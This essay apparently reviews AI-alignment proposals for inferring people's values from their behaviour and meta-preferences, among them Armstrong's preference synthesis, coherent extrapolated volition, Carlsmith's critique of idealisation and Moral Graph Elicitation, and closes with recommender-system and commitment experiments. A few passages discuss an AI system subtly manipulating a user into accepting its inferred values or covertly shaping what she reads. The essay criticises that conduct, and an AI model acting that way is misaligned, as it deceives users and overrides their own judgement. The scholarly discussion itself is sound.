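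Inferred values also depend on what the observer assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) uses a small artificial problem with two experts who discounted future rewards at different rates. For any pair of discount rates an observer might assume, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, explained the experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40 per cent of these reward functions gave poor results on new tasks. Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem in economics, where researchers often fix the reward for one option in advance. If they choose the wrong number, their model may still fit the data perfectly but make wrong predictions about new conditions. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of how human preferences lead to behaviour, so they study how wrong a model can be before inferences from it become unreliable.

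*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that keeps every reward function consistent with the behaviour of several imperfect people, allowing each a margin of error. This could work well for a task like parking a car, where people want much the same thing, but it would be a poor way to study the three women at the sink, who behave identically for different reasons.

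A person's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions people who approved of a simulated robot hand in a video because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the designers know what the viewers believed, they can take the approval as a sign that grasping is good. Lang and Forré prove that, in their setting, a sufficiently complete model of a person's beliefs removes the ambiguity about that person's values. Similarly, if we know that the frightened woman still believes her husband might come back, we shouldn't take her clean kitchen as a sign that she likes cleaning.

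People may also not know what they like until they try it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If he knows only that her choices improve until her average loss becomes negligible, he can learn which option is best for her, but no method guarantees that he will learn how much better it is. He can learn more if her choices follow a noisy-choice formula like the one above and her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. For example, a woman whose husband has just left may need months to discover how she likes to spend her evenings. An observer who knows only that her choices are improving in this way could learn which routine suits her best, but might not learn how much better it suits her than the old one.

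## Using preferences about preferences to learn human values

An observer who can't get normative assumptions from a person's behaviour may be able to get them from her opinions about herself. A smoker may say that her craving is only a nuisance, and a man who is ashamed of his prejudice may ask us not to count it among his values. AI researchers call such attitudes meta-preferences. The term covers the higher-order preferences Frankfurt described, as well as preferences about how one's preferences should be formed or weighed, such as a wish to be consistent. Several researchers have proposed that AI systems use meta-preferences to learn what people value. Friedman's objection is a problem for all of these proposals, because upbringing can shape meta-preferences too, but it is a bigger problem for some than for others.

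### Letting people say which motives are biases

Stuart Armstrong suggested this approach in a post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, before he and Mindermann published their theorem. The post starts with conflicts that are hard to describe as true preferences plus random error. People procrastinate although they would prefer to get on with their work. Addicts may want to stay addicted, although before first taking the drug they would have wanted never to start. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system assumes that the person knows her own reward function and tries to maximise it. Armstrong pointed out that this design doesn't specify whether the system should rely on what an addict does or what he says.

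His remedy was to treat the preferences a person's behaviour reveals as what she really values plus a bias, and to let her meta-preferences alone determine the bias. A motive counts as a bias only if she regards it as one. She might object to particular influences, such as prejudice or worry, or want her decisions to have some property they lack, such as consistency over time.

When preferences at different levels conflict, Armstrong gives precedence to the higher level. He illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, heard that there was also cherry, and switched to blueberry. Most people have a second-order preference not to make choices like that. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake does much the same thing, since he would have chosen differently if the largest slice had not been there. He could reasonably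 want an exception for good manners, and this third-order preference would overrule the second-order one. Armstrong gave higher levels precedence only because he saw no clear way to weigh one level against another, and he did not argue that they are more authentic.

In Friedman's case this rule gives the same result as the hierarchical view. Suppose that the woman's hatred of washing up contributes −2 to its value for her and her principle contributes 4.94, as in the dishes formula. She doesn't want the hatred to move her, so the system treats the −2 as a bias and removes it. It infers that washing up is worth 4.94 to her and that without the bias she would do it on more than 99 per cent of nights, rather than the observed 95 per cent. If she regarded her training as the unwelcome influence, the system would remove the 4.94 instead and infer that she would rather leave the dishes. The contented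 woman doesn't regard any of her motives as a bias, so the system infers that she values her role.

Armstrong also worried that a system could influence people's meta-preferences by its choice of questions. The same woman might sincerely answer yes to both "Do you wish you were less lazy about the kitchen?" and "Do you wish your mother had been less strict?" As one precaution, he suggested relying on evidence that the system can no longer affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. But she may have said nothing about her mother in that year, and the system would then have to guess what she would have said if asked.

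### Weighing preferences instead of ranking them

Armstrong later gave up the rule that higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones. He set out a new approach in a research agenda, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The system now starts with comparisons a person makes mentally between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. The system weights each preference by its intensity, extends it to new situations and adds them all together. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences.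 Working through this example suggested that there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

Weights suit how people feel about many of their own reactions, which they may want to keep, lose or only reduce. Few of us would want to lose our fear of touching a fire, while many nervous flyers would gladly lose their fear of planes. Someone on a fairground ride may want to be a little frightened but not terrified. Weights also let a strong first-order preference, such as love for a particular person, survive a vague meta-preference against it.

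The woman in Friedman's case still does rather badly. Suppose her wish not to be moved by her hatred halves its weight, from −2 to −1. Washing up then scores 3.94, compared with 2.94 if the system had ignored her meta-preferences. Her upbringing has counted twice, because it produced both the principle and the wish to weaken the hatred that opposes it. Even if the hatred kept its full weight, a meta-preference against the principle would have to cut the principle's weight by about 60 per cent for the system to infer that she would rather leave the dishes.

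A designer could try to prevent this double counting by discounting any meta-preference that has the same source as the preference it supports. But good principles and the meta-preferences that support them usually share a source too. A child who learns to be honest generally learns at the same time to disapprove of her own temptation to lie, and we wouldn't want a system to conclude from this that she values honesty less than she thinks.

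Nobody has an opinion about everything, so the system also has to consider how a person would answer questions she hasn't thought about. Armstrong restricts these to brief hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind, because a long conversation can create preferences she didn't have before. This restriction protects a wife from a system that might argue her into leaving her marriage or staying in it. It also excludes the kind of education Diana Meyers favoured, in which women explore their feelings and imagine other lives. A brief question might bring out the resentment of the woman who hates the dishes, but it would probably reveal little about the contented woman.

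The procedure does correct factual mistakes. The system should discount the contented woman's deference to her husband if she defers only because she believes that women can't understand money, but keep it if she defers because she thinks a wife should. Armstrong accepts this kind of result, and says that a bigoted person's inferred values would be bigoted. He wanted a workable summary of what people prefer now, not a philosophical ideal of what they ought to prefer.

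He also expected that someone told by a machine "this is what you really prefer" would be likely to disagree, partly because she dislikes being told. Armstrong suggested involving people in the process, and also wondered whether a system might subtly manipulate them into accepting a result that its designers were confident was safe. Manipulating them seems a bad idea, because a person's refusal might be a sign that the system has left something out, just as Friedman thought the homemaker's unhappiness was a sign that her principle needed revising. Manipulating her until she agreed would remove that sign and create another contented case.

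### What people would want if they knew more

Other proposals appeal to what a person would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better, which here is box B.

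Yudkowsky then applies the idea to a person with conflicting desires. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted to do. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

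We may find this conclusion easy to accept partly because we dislike murder. Suppose instead that Fred comes from a family that believes in blood feuds. He thinks he has a duty to kill Steve, is ashamed of his reluctance, and hopes to become a harder man. If we extrapolate his wish to be a better person by his own standards, it now favours the murder. Yudkowsky could reply that this Fred would give up the feud if he learned more. Perhaps he would, but then the new knowledge would have changed his mind, not his wish to be better.

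Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to these conditions. The AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agreed, so it probably wouldn't decide who does the dishes in one household. It would still have to extrapolate each person's wishes before looking for agreement.

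The woman in Friedman's case may reach opposite conclusions about what she wants, depending on which improvement comes first. Suppose she first gets the self-control she wishes she had, and her reluctance fades. When she then learns how her upbringing conditioned her, she has little reason to resent it and may even be grateful. But if she learns about the conditioning first, while she still hates the dishes, she may reject her principle, and with it her wish to be less reluctant.

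Yudkowsky anticipated that some people's wishes would be hard to predict or would contradict one another. He wanted an early version of the system to leave the matter pending and call a programmer when this uncertainty was too great. He also measured how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain to the person. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B. The contented woman might reject her role only after years of education and argument, if she ever did.

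Yudkowsky thought a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI needed different precautions, and wanted it to be much more reluctant to act on a distant extrapolation than to refrain from acting because of one. On this approach, if a better-informed version of the contented woman would regret her life, an AI might have a reason not to make that life harder to leave, but much less reason to break up her marriage.

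### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in a particular place in its program. We could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence while keeping its goal the same. Carlsmith assumes that people's values aren't written down in any such place in their minds. On the view he examines, a person's values are whatever the idealisation produces, so we can't choose the right idealisation by checking which one preserves them.

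Giving a person all the facts may not be a neutral way to idealise her. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. A contented wife and her husband might likewise see a feminist novel as brainwashing before she reads it. Facts also don't settle how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, and the order in which she learns the facts may affect what she ends up valuing.

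We could instead use whatever idealisation the person herself prefers. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Many people would remove the cruel desire from an idealised Harriet. Carlsmith, like Watson, asks why a desire about another desire should have priority. Harriet could also be wrong about which idealisation to trust, and this approach gives her no way to find out.

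Asking whether she would choose a procedure after going through it doesn't help. According to *On the limits of idealized values*, almost any procedure could pass that test, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might describe the experience as "seeing the light". The contented woman's upbringing passes easily, since she is glad she had it.

Carlsmith thinks different idealisations might still agree to a useful extent. If the contented woman would reject her role whether she travelled, read history or lived alone for a year, that is better evidence about her values than a change of mind after one persuasive book. But he doubts that any idealised self can have final authority, and thinks people must partly create their values by choosing. If he is right, there may sometimes be no answer yet for an AI system to discover, however well it understands her.

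Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that the standard conditions for idealising someone are themselves meta-preferences. These conditions include rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and plenty of time. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Friedman's woman thinks she is most herself when she is standing at the sink, furious, then calming her down before asking what she wants biases the answer towards her principle.

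I think this argument works well against calm reflection but less well against information. Fred wants the diamond, so he has a reason to want to know which box it is in, whatever he thinks about idealisation. Correcting someone's mistakes about how to get what they want needs much less support from their meta-preferences than deciding between two things they want. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, later took the same position.

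### Limits on how a system may change people

People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Someone may enjoy a kind of music and be glad that she does, but object when she learns that a streaming service set out to give her the taste. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. This view also rules out induced addiction, but permits learning and deliberate character planning.

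Applied to preferences a person already has, this test resembles Christman's and has the same problem with the contented woman. It is more useful as a limit on what an AI system does next. The system can ask whether she minds being influenced in some new way without first deciding whether her upbringing was legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, express limits of this kind mathematically. They divide a person's preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. The system tries to improve her well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One constraint limits conflict between the layers:

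J = D(0) + g × D(1) + g² × D(2) + … ≤ ε

Here D(t) is the amount of disagreement between the layers at time t, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant disagreement count for less. The total, J, must not exceed a tolerance, ε.

Kanwal and Tran suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one measure of disagreement. It compares the probabilities that two layers would give to each action. In the dishes example, the woman's feelings alone would have her wash up on 12 per cent of nights, and her principle alone on more than 99 per cent. The divergence is about 0.70 on a scale from 0, where the layers agree, to 1, where they are completely opposed. It would fall to 0 if a system removed either her hatred or her principle. So the constraint penalises conflict without favouring either side, and the contented woman satisfies it perfectly.

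Kanwal and Tran's second constraint concerns how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This suits the pianist who fought her parents over her lessons and is now grateful for them. But a system could satisfy both constraints by turning Friedman's woman into the contented one, who would have no conflict and no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to rest on accurate beliefs and want to limit manipulation, and preventing this outcome would depend mostly on those further requirements.

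Kanwal and Tran discuss a more cautious rule from the computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues. It permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that such a system would often do nothing. In Friedman's case, however, the rule could allow a dishwasher, which would satisfy both the woman's desire for a clean kitchen and her desire to avoid washing up. It would not allow the system to lecture her about duty or to campaign against it.

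### Asking for reasons

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons. Preferences are evidence of these values and reasons, but a system that records only preferences will often be wrong about what people want in new situations. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs these standards against each other as far as she can, and then acts.

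Friedman's woman might consider whether the kitchen is clean, whether she has done her duty, whether the work is fairly shared and how tired she is. If a system learned separately how much each of these matters to her, it could better predict what she would want if her husband offered to wash up. It might find that she cares about a clean kitchen but not about who cleans it. It still would not learn whether duty should count as one of her own standards or as something her upbringing imposed on her.

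Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend giving decisions more weight as evidence the longer people have thought about them. This would help with impulse purchases. In Friedman's case, it seems to favour the woman's principle, which she may have spent years thinking about, over her hatred, which she simply feels. A system would need some way to tell whether she had questioned the principle during those years or only repeated it to herself.

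They recognise that people can adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that the new preferences are no better informed than the old. So they propose that an AI assistant should act as a good assistant should, instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it admits that some choices have no best answer. It may give the person's values priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.

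This seems a sensible way to treat both women. If the woman who hates the dishes asks for a cleaning rota, a good assistant would write one, but might also notice that she complains about the job every night and ask whether she wants to share it. It would help the contented woman run her household and leave room for her to change her mind. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the definition of a good assistant to negotiation among everyone affected. Where most people think a wife should do the housework, they may decide that a good assistant reminds her to do it. Her conditioning would then influence the system through her neighbours' opinions instead of her own.

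Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and the effects of social pressure. Researchers can try to correct for this by ignoring choices made under addiction or by adding meta-preferences, but someone still has to decide what counts as addiction or adequate information, and no list of preferences contains the answer. Edelman and colleagues would rather state such assumptions openly. They favour what they call thick models of value, which specify what kind of thing a value is and how values support one another, while leaving people free to hold different values.

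Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviews people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, and counts a criterion as a value only if it matters to them for more than its usefulness. Some participants first wanted to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult experienced mentors and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another.

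In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This shows that people accept the procedure, but not that it finds what they really value. An interviewer that asks someone to look beyond a slogan may help her discover what she values, or suggest a more respectable value instead.

The procedure might help in Friedman's case if the woman could say what she notices when the kitchen is dirty. If she thinks mainly about what her mother-in-law would say, she may be responding to social pressure. If she notices that her children have nowhere pleasant to sit, she seems to care about something besides the rule. The contented woman may attend to her husband's comfort for its own sake, which would count as a value. Other participants might think she would be wiser to attend to her own interests too, but that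 would be their judgement.

AI companies also describe in ordinary language how their assistants should behave, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and OpenAI's Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues argue that such text is an unreliable basis for reasoning about values. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

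An instruction to do what users would endorse on reflection would leave a similar gap. Suppose Friedman's woman asks an assistant to nag her until the kitchen is clean. She will endorse the nagging if she reflects by consulting her principles, but she may decide that she has had enough if reflection includes attending to her emotions, as in Friedman's later account. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of reflection the assistant should imagine. It works better for someone who asks for help to stop smoking, because most smokers who want to quit would give the same answer after either kind of reflection.

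### Honest answers that conditioning produced

People sometimes misreport their preferences to avoid punishment, which social scientists call preference falsification. An observer may be able to prevent this by promising secrecy. Threats that have changed what a person wants are harder to deal with, because she then reports the trained preference sincerely. A girl whose family punishes any sign of sexual interest may learn to hide it, and later to feel disgusted by it. Her disgust may continue after she marries, even though her family now tells her that sex is good. If an AI system asked what she wanted, she could give an honest answer that the threats had produced.

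Some writers on AI alignment think a system should look for the preferences a person had before anyone threatened her. If it relies on the principles she sincerely holds, it may serve the people who made the threats. This is a stronger form of Friedman's objection, because it implies that the system should usually satisfy the original impulse.

Others reply that neither set of preferences is simply the real one. A child who wants sweets at every meal doesn't have a truer view of food than the adult he becomes, even if his restraint began with his parents' nagging. A community sometimes knows about dangers that a young person has yet to discover. Defenders of the original impulses answer that moral disapproval can make sweets more tempting and so create some of the greed it is meant to control. This may well be true, but then the impulse is partly a product of the training, and removing the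 training's influence would not uncover a desire that had been there all along.

The preferences a person had before anyone threatened her can also be hard to identify because all children grow up under some pressure, and we have to decide which pressures to ignore the effects of. One suggestion is to ignore the effects of those that nearly all reasonable people would reject on reflection. But this is another idealisation, and we would have to specify how these people should reflect. The suggestion still helps with violence and threats, which almost nobody would defend as ways of forming a preference, though it helps less with a strict but loving upbringing.

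An observer can sometimes learn more by comparing people. If every girl in a village grows up to say that a wife should keep a clean kitchen, he learns little about any one woman from her agreement. He learns more if three of her sisters have rejected the principle and she has kept it, even though nobody would punish her for giving it up. The comparison suggests that training alone doesn't explain why she holds the principle, though it doesn't prove that the principle is her own.

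### Entrenching a principle or overruling it

The table compares the main proposals. The verdicts on the two women are applications of each method, since none of the proposals discusses them.

| Method | What the system learns from | How it settles conflicts | The woman who hates the dishes | The contented woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher levels win | Her behaviour and her views about her own biases | The highest relevant preference decides | Treats her hatred as a bias | Accepts her role |
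| Weighted preferences | Comparisons she makes in her mind | Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences | Probably favours her principle | Accepts her role unless it rests on a factual mistake |
| Extrapolated volition | A model of her mind, and facts she lacks | Asks what she would want if she knew more and were closer to her ideal | May depend on which improvement comes first | Depends on how far the system extrapolates |
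| Coherence and later endorsement | Her preferences at several levels over time | Limits lasting conflict and regret | Could permit removing either side | Finds no conflict |
| The good assistant | Her values and reasons, and shared standards for assistants | Leaves hard choices to her | Helps her think about the arrangement | Respects her role and leaves room for change |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interviews, and judgements about which values are wiser | Favours values that participants judge wiser | Depends on what she pays attention to | Counts her concern for her husband as a value, though others may rank it low |

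A system that relies on a conditioned principle may entrench the conditioning by praising the woman for obeying and helping her suppress her doubts. But if the system discounts the principle, it may overrule what she says about her own life, and she may have no effective way to object. Berlin's warning about people who claim to know what others' real selves want applies with more force to a system that talks to her every day.

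How serious each mistake is depends on what the system does. A cleaning rota does little to entrench anything, and it would be insulting to refuse to write one because she might be a victim of her upbringing. But if the system secretly chose what she read in order to weaken her attachment to her role, it would wrong her even if her principle came from conditioning. In ordinary matters like these, I think overruling her is the worse risk, because she can throw away a rota but can't easily resist an influence she doesn't know about.

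The case is different if she asks the system to help her stop hating the dishes. Her hatred is the main evidence that something may be wrong with her principle, so if the system follows her higher-order preference and removes the hatred, she may never have a reason to reconsider. Talking her out of the principle could cause a similar problem, because she would lose the point of view from which she might have defended it. Before helping with either change, an assistant could ask what she hates about the job and suggest changing the arrangement first.

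The contented woman offers no such evidence, so a system has less reason to think it has misunderstood her. But it can still take care over decisions that are hard to reverse. If she wants to close her only bank account because her husband handles the money, an assistant can explain what would happen if he died or left her. She has reason to want this information by her own standards, since she could hardly look after her family without money. If she understands the risk and still wants to close the account, the assistant should accept that the decision is hers.

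## Experiments comparing what people choose with what they want to want

Asking people about their desires is worthwhile only if their answers add to what their behaviour already shows. Researchers have tested this mainly on recommender systems, the programs that select the articles, videos or posts a person sees. Most learn from clicks and viewing time. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that these systems cannot infer second-order preferences from such data and would have to ask users directly.

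### Articles people would ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The second rating comes close to measuring a second-order desire, although some people may have taken the question to mean "how good would it be for me to read this?"

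The researchers trained one set of models to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. Each participant then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles. Depending on the participant's group, this was the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models picked different articles.

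| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (seven-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (seven-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (seven-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

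Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had declined it, but these results did not depend on whether they had chosen it.

So people enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but valued them more. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users would be better off if recommenders learned their ideals. They may be right, but feeling better off after following an ideal isn't independent evidence that the ideal is a good one. Someone who believes she ought to read about personal finance will probably think that doing so was good for her, whatever the source of the belief. The woman who hates the dishes might dislike every minute of half an hour at the sink and still call it time well spent. Participants also gave their reactions straight after reading, so the experiment could not detect regret a month later.

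Participants' ideals in the first study may have been more alike than their wants. On the 100-point scale of actual preference, the article the models picked for each person scored 6.6 points higher than the single most popular article. On the ideal scale, personalising gained only 3.2 points. Participants may have had the same idea of what a well-informed person reads, or financial advice may be useful to almost everybody, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

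### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of Twitter's algorithm, which at the time ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, linger or otherwise engage. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

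Participants rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24.

The study's evidence about behaviour came from Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent longer on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. The study therefore didn't compare each person's clicks with the same person's wishes. Wanting to see a tweet is still a first-order desire, even if a survey gives people more time to think about it. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel, but nobody asked them later whether they stood by their answers.

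Milli and colleagues then used the answers to reorder each person's roughly twenty tweets. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This is some evidence against social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, because participants who only wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents too. People may still have learned from their own party whom to dislike, however. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, and hostility fell sharply. That improvement came partly from the researchers' own values.

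Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 and asked how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between people's own values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. In a replication, this second correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

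Likes and reposts matched people's stated values much better than replies did, which is the most useful result for anyone inferring values. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts, depending on the person's party, but were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans for replies. People often reply because a post offends them, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply is evidence that someone cares about something, but often about the opposite of what the post expresses. These correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and reposts are public, so some people may choose them with an audience in mind. The survey also asked about people's general values, which may be conditioned too, rather than which desires they wanted to have.

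### Asking people to describe their ideals

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. They excluded four people who had no such gap between what they said they wanted and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is. To make participants less likely to give answers that made them look good, they asked them to design a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying.

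This method avoids embarrassment by asking about somebody else, but the answers may not reveal what the respondent wants for herself. The woman who hates the dishes could easily include a clean kitchen in her plan for an imaginary housewife's evening because she knows the standard, whether or not she wants to live by it.

People may also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the purpose of the feed, its topics, and details they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed based on the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one based on their first description, and 23 per cent were neutral. Others received similar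 instructions without an interviewer, and their preferences split almost evenly between their first and second feeds, so the interview itself seems to have helped.

The interview may have produced this result partly by giving people new preferences. Kanwal and Tran argue that measuring a preference always risks changing it. In a well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although both figures described the same odds. It is reassuring that so many participants preferred the feed from the interview, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to be the kind of person who enjoys it.

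*PILOT* (2025) describes another system for Bluesky, which lets people react to posts as they browse, write rules, and inspect and correct what the system has recorded about them. In two studies, participants kept switching between these methods. This is similar to the process Friedman recommended, in which people check their principles against their impulses and their impulses against their principles. A user whose rule is "serious news only" may notice that she keeps reacting happily to jokes, and can then change either the rule or her habits. However, the studies focused on making such controls usable and did not test whether the preferences people ended up with were more their own.

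People seem to know what they will enjoy. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), users of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate particular films. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all of the site's machine signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals reduced the error by a quarter. Users who were surest of their guesses were somewhat too optimistic, and most requests for a guess went unanswered. A guess about a film can be checked against the later rating, but the nearest equivalent for a second-order desire is whether the person still endorses it after living by it for a while. None of these recommender studies followed people for long enough to find out.

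### Paying to restrict oneself

Saying in a survey that you would like to use your phone less commits you to nothing. Accepting a restriction on your phone use, or paying for one, is stronger evidence that you mean it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, analysed data from 1,933 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use in 2020. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and YouTube. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and still had such limits in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the group's use of six tempting apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

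Other participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, and in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Given a choice between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24 per cent said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

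Both groups reported less compulsive use and a better match between their ideal and actual screen time. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people offered the bonus. The gain came mostly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. So participants moved closer to their ideal screen time without becoming noticeably happier, at least in the first few weeks.

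Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps. They define a self-control problem as consuming more now than one would have chosen in advance. They assume, as Evans and colleagues do in their model of people tempted by doughnuts, that the earlier plan is the person's real preference and the later scrolling is a lapse.

The participants' ideals may also reflect a common belief that phones are bad for people. Only 0.5 per cent said they used their phones too little, 42 per cent said their use was about right, and the rest said it was too much. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect.

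The data are now six years old. In an update, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short videos have become much more popular since the experiment, which may have changed how addictive these apps are. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it. For example, someone who wants to spend an hour less on Instagram may greatly value the rest of her time there.

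*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Members could only lose money by accepting the condition, so accepting it looks like a sign that a person wants to make herself exercise. Of those asked, 64 per cent accepted a condition of at least 8 visits, 49 per cent accepted 12, and 32 per cent accepted 16.

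But the researchers also offered people $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts. According to a later summary by Carrera and colleagues, about half of the people who committed themselves to going more also did so to going less. Few people can have wanted both, so some had probably misjudged what the offer was worth or felt that they ought to say yes.

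Carrera and colleagues also measured whether people wanted to change in another way. Suppose someone expects to visit the gym eight times. An extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her, so if she would pay $10 for it, the additional $2 suggests that she values the push to go more often. On average, participants valued getting themselves to the gym at between $1.78 and $3.00 a visit. Yet the people who valued this most were no more likely to accept the contracts. When the researchers told some members how often people overestimate their future attendance, these members valued the push more but accepted fewer contracts to exercise. The researchers estimated that people who accepted such contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average.

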